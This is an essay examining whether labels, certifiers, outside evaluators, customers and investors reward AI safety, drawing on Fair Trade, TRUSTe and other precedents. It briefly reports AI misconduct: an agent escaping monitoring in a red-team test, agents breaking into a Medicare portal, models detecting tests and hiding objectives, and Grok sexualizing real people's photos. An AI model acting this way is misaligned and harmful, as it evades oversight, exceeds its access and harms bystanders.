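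### How a label works

Fair Trade is a label for coffee, tea, cocoa and other crops from poorer countries. A network of nonprofits writes the standards, inspects the farms and licenses the mark to traders and shops. The rules forbid forced and child labor, and they generally limit membership to small family farms that have formed a cooperative. In return, buyers must pay at least a set price, which is meant to cover the average cost of sustainable production, according to *The Economics of Fair Trade* (2022). They also pay a few cents more per pound for projects that the cooperative's members choose.

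Since 2004, the farmers have paid for their own inspections. Many labels work this way because the producer who wants the mark has the clearest reason to pay. But an inspector who fails too many applicants loses income.

The extra money shoppers spend on organic food covers a costlier way of farming, while the extra they spend on Fair Trade goods should leave the farmer with more profit. A safety label for AI would be closer to the organic label, since the extra money would have to pay for safety work.

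With a label, buyers can read about a credence quality, which is one they can't check for themselves even after using the product. They still rely on trust, but in the certifier instead of the producer.

### What shoppers pay for a label

In a 2006 survey, more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar a pound extra for Fair Trade coffee. People like to look generous in surveys, so *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira) studied what shoppers did in 26 New England stores of one supermarket chain in 2008 and 2009.

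The first experiment tested the label alone. For four weeks, half of the stores put a Fair Trade label on the bins of two popular coffees, while the other half used a label of the same size and color that showed only the supplier's brand. Then the stores swapped. Both coffees were Fair Trade certified, and their prices stayed the same throughout. Sales were about 10% higher with the Fair Trade label.

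In a second experiment, the stores raised the prices of both coffees by a dollar a pound and put up a sign linking the increase to Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, whose price rose from $11.99 to $12.99, did not fall, but this result is imprecise, and a fall of more than 10% would also fit the data. Sales of the cheaper coffee, whose price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, fell by about 30%, and many of its buyers seem to have switched to the only coffee still selling at $10.99.

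Some shoppers will pay about 8% more for an ethical product, while others want it only if it costs no extra. Around that time, Fair Trade had just over 3% of the American retail coffee market.

### When anyone can join

De Janvry, McIntosh and Sadoulet found in *Fair Trade and Free Entry* (2015) that little of the higher price of Fair Trade coffee reached farmers. They studied the 1997 to 2009 records of a large association of Central American coffee cooperatives. The association sometimes sold part of a delivery as Fair Trade and the rest as ordinary coffee, so they could compare prices for identical beans.

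Let *s* be the share of certified coffee that a cooperative manages to sell as Fair Trade, *m* the extra price per pound on those sales, and *c* the cost of certification per pound. Each certified pound then earns the cooperative an extra

s·m − c

Any cooperative that meets the rules can join, and new ones have a reason to as long as this amount is positive. But demand for Fair Trade coffee is limited, so each newcomer takes some of the sales, *s* falls, and the gain eventually disappears. If *m* is 10 cents and *c* is 3 cents, the gain reaches zero when *s* falls to 30%.

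The association never sold more than 28% of its coffee as Fair Trade in any year. During a slump in coffee prices from 2001 to 2003, Fair Trade coffee sold for about 60 cents a pound more than ordinary coffee, but the gain averaged over all certified coffee was 10.4 cents a pound. From 2005 to 2009, that average gain was 1.8 cents, less than the 3 cents that certification cost. The local certifiers earned a fee for every certificate, so they had no reason to limit how many they issued.

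The New England shoppers paid their extra dollar in the last two of those years. They could not have learned from anything on the coffee bin that a large group of growers was losing money on certification.

This is only one association, though the few worldwide estimates suggest that it sold a fairly typical share of its coffee as Fair Trade. Free entry is also less of a threat to a safety label than to Fair Trade. If every newcomer has to do the safety work, entry increases safety, and the price only has to cover the cost of that work. The danger for AI is certificates that are cheap to get, from certifiers who earn more by issuing more of them.

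### Members who do not improve

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a code of more than 100 management practices. Companies were supposed to keep reducing their waste, but the code didn't specify by how much. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Companies graded their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

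Responsible Care worked like a product label, because members could point to it as evidence of good conduct. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of other American chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and adjusted for each plant's size and type of product. Members polluted more than similar companies at the start. Afterwards they improved no faster than the others, and by some measures more slowly.

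The evidence that polluters joined to shield themselves from criticism is thin. The association made the code a condition of membership, so many of the polluters were probably members before the code existed. King and Lenox also found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later. They did show that a company could belong for years without cleaning up any faster.

The code could still have helped without the comparison showing it, if the companies that joined found it unusually hard to reduce pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, a study of 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join that had little to do with the plant itself, such as strict air pollution rules at the company's other plants. Membership still did not reduce pollution. In several versions of the analysis, it raised toxic air pollution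 relative to a plant's workforce by 7% to 9%, about as much as the industry usually cut in a year. Both studies end before 2002, when the program began to require independent certification.

The evidence that a label can attract the wrong firms is stronger for TRUSTe, a company that sold privacy seals to websites, including eBay and Microsoft. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, points out that a seal is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. To test whether TRUSTe's seal met this condition, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up at websites with a new email address, counted the junk mail that followed, and installed the sites' downloads to look for spyware.

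In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman examined more than 500,000 popular sites and found that 5.4% of those with a TRUSTe seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest. An untrustworthy site was therefore about 2.2 times as likely as a trustworthy one to have the seal. One certified site promised free gifts, and registering there led to 485 emails a week.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every certified site had to change something before certification. SiteAdvisor's tests did not exactly match TRUSTe's privacy rules, and Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But TRUSTe had revoked only two certificates in ten years, and none of the 3,416 complaints it received after January 2003 led it to require any change from a member. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had skipped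 more than 1,000 of the annual checks it had promised, and the company settled (FTC, 2015).

Edelman suggests that a worthless seal can survive if some buyers are slow to see through it. TRUSTe's first members were respectable companies that gave the seal a good name, and more dubious sites could later profit from that name. An AI label might follow the same course, since the first developers to adopt it would probably be the ones with the least to hide. Edelman's results also suggest that stricter rules help, because BBBOnLine, a rival seal with somewhat higher requirements, did identify safer sites.

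### When large companies leave

A label also becomes less effective when large companies decide they can do without it. De Janvry and colleagues mention Whole Foods, which created its own "Whole Trade" label, and the American certifier Fair Trade USA, which left the international organization at the end of 2011 because it wanted to include many more farmers and workers. In 2016, Cadbury's owner moved its main chocolate bars from Fairtrade certification to its own program, Cocoa Life. A year later, the British supermarket Sainsbury's began to replace the Fairtrade mark on its own tea with the words "Fairly Traded".

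A company's own scheme can be as strict as the one it replaces, but the company can rewrite the rules whenever they become expensive. The new scheme also gives shoppers another label to tell apart from the rest. Frontier AI developers already write their own safety policies, and most customers would recognize Google's name sooner than any certifier's. A shared label would therefore depend more on the developers than they would on it.

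### Whether the law makes labels last

Organic food and dolphin-safe tuna, two American labels that have lasted, both have legal definitions. Congress ordered a national organic standard in 1990, but the standard took full effect only in October 2002. Organic sales grew by around 20% a year in between, according to figures that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, so federal enforcement can't have created the demand. But the law replaced a confusing mixture of state and private standards with a single definition that no large company could weaken on its own.

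Organic farmers still pay their own inspectors, and the law has not stopped fraud. In 2019, a court sentenced a Missouri farmer to ten years in prison for a scheme that sold more than $140 million of grain as organic, though most of it was not. Inspections had failed to stop the scheme for years. However, the penalty was far harsher than any that TRUSTe's members risked.

In April 1990, StarKist, the largest American tuna canner, promised to stop buying tuna from boats that surrounded dolphins with their nets, and its two main rivals immediately followed. Hainmueller and colleagues cite a study of shop sales which found that canned tuna then gained market share. Congress defined "dolphin-safe" later that year, after the industry had acted. The label had practical advantages that AI safety lacks. Three companies sold most of the tuna, and observers on the boats could count dead dolphins.

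Legal backing alone is not enough. In 2010, government investigators submitted 20 invented products to Energy Star, the federal label for efficient appliances, and won approval for 15, including a gasoline-powered alarm clock. At the time, the program largely accepted manufacturers' own claims. A label can also last without much help from the law. Kosher certification has done so for about a century, probably because many of its buyers care intensely and warn one another about lax certifiers. The law seems to help mainly by setting a fixed definition and punishing lies, and few voluntary labels can do either as well on their own.

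### A government label that has not reached the shops

The US Cyber Trust Mark was supposed to combine a voluntary label with government authority. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the program in March 2024 for internet-connected household devices. Private companies would run it, and the FCC (2026) reported that it had conditionally approved 11 of them, led by the testing company UL Solutions.

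The FCC paused its Cyber Trust Mark program in June 2025 over UL's testing sites in China and its joint venture with a Chinese firm, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026). UL stepped down as administrator that December. The FCC did not replace it until April 2026, when it chose an industry group called the ioXt Alliance (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance*, 2026).

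By late 2026, shoppers still could not buy a product with the Cyber Trust Mark. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *FCC commissioner hopes Cyber Trust Mark products reach shoppers within a year* that Olivia Trusty, the commissioner in charge, hoped this would change within a year. The FCC was still consulting on basic rules, with comments due by December 23. Under its proposal, manufacturers would have to renew each certificate every three years, and baby monitors, security cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026).

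Some of this delay came from reviewing the lead administrator's own interests, and any credible AI label would require the same review. But developers often replace their models within months, so a three-year certificate would usually outlast the model it described.

### A proposed certificate for AI

The case for certifying AI starts from the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" ("lemon" is American slang for a bad used car). Suppose a good used car is worth $10,000 and a bad one $4,000, and buyers can't tell them apart. If half the cars are good, buyers will offer about $7,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only the bad cars are left on the market.

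Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that AI companies face the same problem. The companies all describe their products in the same reassuring language, so buyers discount every claim equally and a careful company can't charge more for its care. Publishing more information doesn't solve this, because nobody verifies it. It can also hurt the company, because competitors and anyone who wants to sue can use a list of its product's weaknesses.

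In a survey of 56 venture capital practitioners, 73% thought that companies with better practices would probably do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues also scored ten existing schemes, from the European Union's AI Act to companies' own software tools. They judged that six gave the market no usable signal of quality, three gave a partial one, and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label gave a strong one.

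One proposal is an independent certificate with several levels. The lowest would use evidence that responsible companies already collect, such as safety tests and incident records. Higher levels would require increasingly good evidence that the product benefits people. One model for the certificate is LEED, a rating for green buildings that awards points in several areas and doesn't demand a perfect score in any of them. Another is SOC 2, an audit of how well a company protects its customers' data. No law requires SOC 2, but it became almost compulsory for many software suppliers once business customers began to insist on it.

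The proposal is right that buyers need someone else to check safety claims. But a buyer who can't judge an AI model may not be able to judge its certifier either, as the TRUSTe case shows, so certification can move the lemons problem to the certifiers instead of solving it. Papakonstantinou and colleagues recognize that companies could capture the certifiers, so they want certifiers to have no conflict of interest with the industry, publish their methods and submit to outside oversight. Those conditions are sensible, but certifiers would also need income that doesn't depend on pleasing applicants.

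SOC 2 is an encouraging precedent for some kinds of safety. Customers insist on it because their own data is at risk, and they might insist on a similar audit of an AI agent that could delete their records. They would have much less reason to insist on an audit that covered harm to strangers.

Awarding points for benefits could make this worse, because a very useful product might earn a high rating despite weak protection against misuse unless the minimum standard for dangerous behavior were strict. Papakonstantinou and colleagues want a minimum standard for risk. They also warn that the most capable models increasingly detect tests and adjust their behavior, so even an honest certifier could be wrong.

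### Outside evaluators at AI companies

Leading developers currently come closest to certification when they invite outside evaluators, who inspect the company and publish reports but don't award a label. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

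In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These arrangements avoid some of the faults of TRUSTe and Responsible Care. The evaluators see the company from the inside, whereas TRUSTe relied heavily on complaints and self-reporting by websites. Readers also learn more from a detailed report than from a seal that looks the same on every site.

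Evaluators have already published unwelcome findings. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, released by METR in October 2026, reports on three weeks of testing by two researchers, from METR and Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to escape OpenAI's monitoring. They also found that, when the tests began, the company was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model is trained by trial and error. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models, whereas the thousands of complaints TRUSTe received never led to a comparable change.

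But the developer still decides whom to admit and on what terms. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away, and the agencies they work for can order it to change. METR can only publish, though this gives it more freedom than bank examiners, whose reports are normally confidential.

Inspectors who depend on fees have a reason to be lenient, and evaluators who depend on access could have one too. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, but it can't evaluate a company that denies it access. An evaluator that expects to need access again next year has a reason to be tactful, even if nobody asks it to be. It may also miss problems that lie outside the agreed scope.

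Buyers would also struggle to compare the results. The evaluators have different access, study different questions and follow different publication rules, so a critical report may only mean that one developer let its evaluators see more. This penalizes openness, which is close to the problem the certificate is supposed to solve. And as under Responsible Care, a company that does badly faces no automatic consequence and can still release its model unless customers, staff or a regulator object.

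## Whether buyers of AI pay for safety

An evaluator's criticism costs a developer money only if customers act on it, and customers' reasons to act vary. A bank has to trust a model with its records. A consumer often pays nothing and can delete an app in seconds. A software maker that builds AI into its products can avoid frontier developers' prices by using an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

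Businesses seem to pay for safety, but mainly for safety that protects them. Consumers rewarded one ethical stand in early 2026, but few seem to have left after incidents that harmed other people. Software makers care a lot about price.

### What businesses look for

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, and its executives say that safety work makes its model Claude dependable. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'*, quoted Amodei as saying that "businesses value trust and reliability". A manager at the software company Salesforce said that its customers, especially in finance and health care, had pushed it to work more closely with Anthropic because they thought Claude was more secure than its rivals. But Kahn concluded that Claude was winning business largely because it was better at tasks such as writing code.

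Two investment firms with stakes in rival developers both reported evidence that businesses choose AI models largely for their capability. Andreessen Horowitz, which owns part of OpenAI, surveyed executives at 100 very large companies and found that 78% of the companies used OpenAI's models and 44% used Anthropic's (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). Executives who had adopted Anthropic's models for programming and data analysis consistently gave rapid gains in capability as the reason. Menlo Ventures, which owns part of Anthropic, put Anthropic well ahead, with 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to models. But Menlo Ventures (2026), in *2026*, also concluded that, for now, "money follows capability".

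Buyers give safety more weight in surveys that ask about their own data. When the research firm Futurum asked companies how they choose an AI supplier, technical expertise came first, but more companies picked data handling and privacy controls (51%) than price (45%). In the survey by Wang and colleagues, more than a third of companies preferred proprietary models, partly because they considered them better for data security. Survey answers don't commit a company to anything, but a company that says it wants its records kept private has an obvious reason to mean it.

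### Which safety businesses buy

Many of Anthropic's customers believe that Claude is harder to trick into revealing company secrets, producing hate speech or explaining how to make a bioweapon, according to Kahn. A leaked secret hurts the customer directly, and hate speech or weapon instructions from a bank's chatbot would embarrass the bank. A business therefore has some reason to want all three protections in the copy of the model it uses.

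A company that buys AI has much less reason to care how other customers use it than how well it works for its own purposes. Anthropic has a team that investigates suspicious users, and Kahn reports that the team caught Chinese hackers using Claude against critical infrastructure in Vietnam. A Canadian insurer that uses Claude to summarize claims gains almost nothing from that work.

A safeguard that customers pay for can still protect outsiders. Anthropic removes some material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, before it trains a model, and it runs filters that check what users ask and what Claude answers. If businesses pay for filters that are hard to trick, the same engineering can make it harder for criminals to misuse the model. But outsiders benefit only where their needs overlap with those of customers. A filter good enough to save a bank from embarrassment may not stop an expert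 who spends weeks looking for a way around it.

Kate Jensen, who runs Anthropic's business in the Americas, described the customers' test as "Does the model do what you asked it to do?" That is a good test of reliability, but a model that helps a thief when asked would also pass.

### Whether businesses pay more for a careful developer

The best evidence of a price premium comes from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and can see what its customers buy. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* reports that in early 2026, about 70% of businesses buying AI for the first time and choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI chose Anthropic. They chose it even though OpenAI's coding tool was cheaper and about as good. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, suggested that Claude had become "cool", and mentioned the backlash against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon.

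That deal can't explain much of the February data, because OpenAI announced it on the last day of the month. Claude had also long been popular with engineers, who often choose their company's tools. Customers were willing to pay Anthropic more, but habit, fashion or small differences in quality may account for part of the premium.

Anthropic still led in October, when 44.8% of the businesses in Ramp's data were its customers, compared with 40.6% for OpenAI, according to Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, explains that the figures cover more than 85,000 American businesses and count a company as a customer if it made a payment of any size during the month. They measure how many customers a developer has, not how much those customers spend.

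Few businesses seem to regard Anthropic or OpenAI as too dangerous to deal with. Among businesses that used at least one of the two, 52% used both, according to Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026). Some of them may reserve their most sensitive work for the developer they trust more, but they still pay the other one.

Cost also limits the value of a good reputation. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* reported that some organizations had cut back on Anthropic's coding tool because of its cost. Kharazian found that the average price of a million tokens fell by 21% in one month in the fall of 2026. The share of spending that went to the most capable models nevertheless rose slightly, to 69.5%. Businesses seem willing to use a cheap model for easy work, but many still pay for the best model when the work is hard.

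Anthropic lost one very large customer, the Pentagon, because it was too strict. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of its AI for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. In September a federal appeals court sided with the Pentagon (Deutscher, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon’s Claude ban*). The military stopped using Claude in October and expanded its work with Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, according to a Korean summary of BBC reporting (정, 2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*).

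The Pentagon is not a typical customer, and the dispute was partly political. President Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company" shortly before the contract ended, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026). But the case shows that safety work can deter a buyer who wants what the developer refuses to supply.

### Consumers and the Pentagon dispute

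More than three-quarters of Americans trust AI only rarely or sometimes, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited by Gioino (2026) in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, and most told Pew that it is advancing too fast. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's weekly users grew from over 800 million in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, a figure OpenAI gave in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*.

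These numbers conflict less than they seem to, partly because the polls cover Americans and the users are all over the world. People can also doubt a chatbot's answers and still find them useful, or worry about what AI will do to society and see no point in giving it up on their own. But OpenAI would be growing much more slowly if general unease made people stop using AI.

The Pentagon dispute gave consumers a clearer choice, because one developer had refused a government demand and its main rival had signed a deal. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that Americans removed the ChatGPT app on Saturday, February 28, at almost four times the previous day's rate. Claude's American downloads rose by 37% on Friday and another 51% on Saturday, and it became the most downloaded app in Apple's American store. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions rose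 by 28% on Friday and 25% on Saturday.

The boycott looks much smaller next to ChatGPT's total audience. Lee reports that the number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% that Saturday, but some of that fall was probably due to the weekend, since many people use ChatGPT for work. The number was only 2% lower than in the previous week. ChatGPT still had about 60 times as many mobile users as Claude.

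In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto uses a deliberately high guess of 10 million users leaving ChatGPT. If 5% of them had been paying, OpenAI would lose about 500,000 subscriptions, worth $10 million a month. Over a year, that is about 0.4% of the roughly $30 billion OpenAI was aiming to earn in 2026.

The same shift of consumers could matter a lot to Anthropic, which had far fewer of them. The number of Americans paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). The estimate is based on card payments by about 28 million people. Growth continued after the surge in March, so the gain was not only a brief reaction driven by anger.

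However, Claude was already becoming more popular before the dispute peaked. 9to5Mac reported that it entered the American App Store's top ten on February 13, after a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT. ChatGPT's share of American app users had also fallen, from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% a year later, according to Alberto, and Fortune (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had gained much of that lost share. Similarweb, one of the firms that measured the surge in Claude's downloads, warned that politics might not be the only cause, according to Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026).

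*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be better aligned than critics had assumed. This interpretation has some support, since Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract and gained many paying customers. But the safety decision was an unusual one. It was easy for consumers to understand, it made headlines for days, and some consumers may have feared that the surveillance would include them. Switching was free, and it also let people who disliked the president take sides. A developer that spends another $10 million testing whether its model helps with bioweapons can't expect any of these advantages.

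### Grok's growth during a scandal

Around New Year 2026, users of Musk's social network X discovered that xAI's chatbot Grok would turn photographs of real people into near-nude images. The victims included women and children who had nothing to do with xAI. Several governments opened investigations, and three American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their stores.

Grok became more popular as the uproar over its sexualized images grew. It rose from 44th place in Apple's app store the day after Christmas to 4th, according to Molla's *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google’s app store rankings*. Its share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, according to Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026).

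An analyst told Reuters that the biggest cause was probably promotion on X, where Grok is in the main menu. Grok's share had also been growing for a year, from 1.9% in January 2025. The scandal may have worked as advertising, and it did not drive away enough people to stop the growth.

Some of the new users may have come for the images. Grok downloads peaked at more than 20 million in January and fell to about 8.3 million in April, after X restricted some functions to paying users, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Social Media Today. Disgust at the images, stronger competitors or the end of a fad could also explain the fall. But if the restriction was the main cause, consumers penalized xAI for a safety measure rather than for the harm.

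Businesses did not avoid the company for long either. In October, 6.3% of the businesses in Ramp's data paid SpaceXAI, as Grok's owner is now called, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian attributes the increase to a good coding product and a popular AI agent. These customers were not the people in the photographs, and they could learn little from the scandal about whether Grok would write good code.

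### OpenAI's disclosures

By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In one, an agent broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

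Ramp's October data show that businesses did not leave OpenAI in large numbers, though it may have missed out on a few new customers. The share of businesses that paid OpenAI stayed at 40.6%, while Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 percentage points. Business spending on OpenAI's tokens grew by 2.1%, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic. OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion weekly users doesn't measure how customers reacted, because OpenAI announced it on September 29, before much of the news.

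Large companies may need more than a month to change suppliers. OpenAI had also just launched a personal agent, new models and new tools for programmers, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. These launches may have hidden some losses. Customers might also have given OpenAI credit for being open about the incidents. Still, an agent that breaks into a government's computers ought to worry businesses that let similar agents into their own. If customers learned a lot about a developer's carefulness from failures like this one, October would have been a good time to see them react.

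### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, had many teenage users and was once valued at more than $1 billion. Families sued it after the deaths of underage users, and it announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December a buyer won its platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, about 3% of the earlier valuation.

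Lawsuits are at least as plausible a cause as customers abandoning an unsafe product, since lawsuits cost money to fight or settle and make investors reluctant to put in more. This is so even though the harm fell on users themselves, which is where reputation should work best. The company also turned away some of its own customers in November 2025, when pressure from lawsuits and regulators led it to stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. Its founders had left for Google in 2024.

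When Character.AI announced the auction result, it said the service would keep running and its user data would go to the new owner, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. A buyer would not pay $32 million for a platform with no users. Character.AI may also have lost users over safety, but the known facts fit a company that ran out of money while many of its customers wanted to stay. That would be less surprising for a chatbot than for an airline, because users get attached to characters and the worried parent is often not the user.

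### Whether advertising safety frightens people

Customers may rarely notice a developer's safety work, but Gioino argues that telling them about it is a mistake, because talking about safety reminds people of danger. By the 1930s, airlines had unwritten rules against advertisements that showed mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance, since any of these might make a reader think of a crash. Pan Am broke with this in the 1980s by advertising its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

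The Pan Am example is weak because the bomb would have ruined the airline's reputation whatever its advertisements had promised. Anthropic's record also counts against the argument, since the company has talked about danger more than most of its rivals and still gained customers faster than OpenAI. Amodei says the public has a low opinion of AI because the industry has not yet delivered enough of the benefits it promised, such as cures for diseases.

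But Gioino could be right about AI in general even if Anthropic has done well. Someone who hears that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the careful company may choose Claude over ChatGPT, or may avoid chatbots entirely. Choosing Claude benefits Anthropic, while avoiding chatbots takes business from every developer, including Anthropic.

Airlines could follow their rule of leaving safety out of advertisements partly because passengers assumed that the government was checking the planes. If an AI developer said as little about safety, its customers would have no way to know that it had done more safety work than its rivals, so it would earn nothing extra for that work.

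### Cheap models that anyone can download

Software makers who want to save money can use open-weight models, and the best of these are Chinese. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting the Chinese models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs consider this a security risk and want to keep the models out of federal contract work.

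They were arguing for a policy, and a few well-known companies don't show how common the practice is. Broader figures from Menlo Ventures show that open-source models account for 19% of businesses' use of AI, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of spending. If both percentages describe the same market, businesses pay less than a fifth as much per unit of use for open-source models as for other models. Part of that gap exists because businesses give the hardest work to the expensive models, and the figures may leave out some of the costs of running a model on a company's own computers.

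Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that cheap Chinese models have so far had no visible effect on the number of businesses paying OpenAI or Anthropic, and suggested that people may be overestimating how widely those models have spread. But it found that many businesses are sensitive to the cost of the best models. This limits how much any developer can raise prices to pay for safety work, at least for tasks that a cheaper model does well enough.

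Open-weight models also reduce demand for data protection, the one kind of safety that businesses clearly want to buy. A company that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send its records to the developer, so it has less need to trust the developer with them. It might still worry about hidden faults in the model, but it has no selfish reason to worry about what strangers do with the same model.

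Some makers of open-weight models take precautions anyway. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one was still far better at hacking.

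Moonshot's precaution did not stop Kimi from being competitive. On December 3, Kimi led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, as Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The index measures ability, not sales, so it doesn't show whether customers liked the precaution, disliked it or never heard of it. Most customers don't need a model that can break into computers, so Moonshot lost unusually little by giving up that capability. It could expect more resistance if it removed something its customers used every day.

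## Whether investors in AI reward safety

Investors could fund some of the safety work that customers won't pay for, because a developer whose caution they like can raise money more cheaply. The best test so far is Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on November 19, 2026, because no other developer has linked its reputation so closely to safety.

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the range it had told investors to expect. That price valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026). The public offering covered 1.127 billion shares (Anthropic, 2026), and business partners bought more in a private sale. The two sales raised $119.5 billion (Dina, *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, 2026). Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion after fees and payments to existing shareholders who sold (Zinner, *Anthropic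 After the IPO*, 2026).

Even a mild preference for safety among investors would be worth a lot at this scale. If Anthropic's reputation for safety raised its share price by 10%, it brought in about $11 billion of the total. But nobody can tell whether it raised the price at all, because there is no otherwise identical developer with a worse reputation to compare Anthropic with.

### What Anthropic told investors

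Before selling shares to the public, a company must publish a prospectus that describes its business and risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 94 of roughly 300 pages to describe its risks. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that misaligned models might cause large-scale harm without any human involvement. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure how well aligned they are.

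Investors still paid more than expected. They had heard the warning before, since Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. A share price is also a poor measure of that danger. If everyone died, Anthropic's shares would be worthless, but so would every other company's shares, government bonds and cash, so an investor who believed the warning would gain nothing by selling Anthropic to buy something else. Investors have more reason to worry about a smaller disaster that would bankrupt Anthropic but not kill them.

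Anthropic is a *public benefit corporation*, a type of American company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. This makes it harder for shareholders to sue directors who give up profit for safety, but it does little to make directors careful. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors strike this balance, and people harmed by the company's products can't. The status also doesn't distinguish Anthropic from its main rival, OpenAI, which adopted the same form in October 2025.

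The refusal that won over consumers in February was a risk for investors. Anthropic also warned in the prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could cause "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that some customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. A district court had largely sided with Anthropic in August, finding that the government had retaliated against it, and Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling for the Pentagon.

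After reading the prospectus closely, Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to sound like a normal company. Mowshowitz also inferred that Anthropic would not slow down on its own and expected to lose to its rivals unless it managed to use AI to build better AI.

Anthropic did not advertise more restraint in its prospectus, which suggests that investors don't pay extra for it. But shareholders can sue a company that breaks promises made in its prospectus, so lawyers write these documents cautiously. Anthropic may have wanted to keep its options open, whatever it thought investors would like.

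### Who can outvote whom

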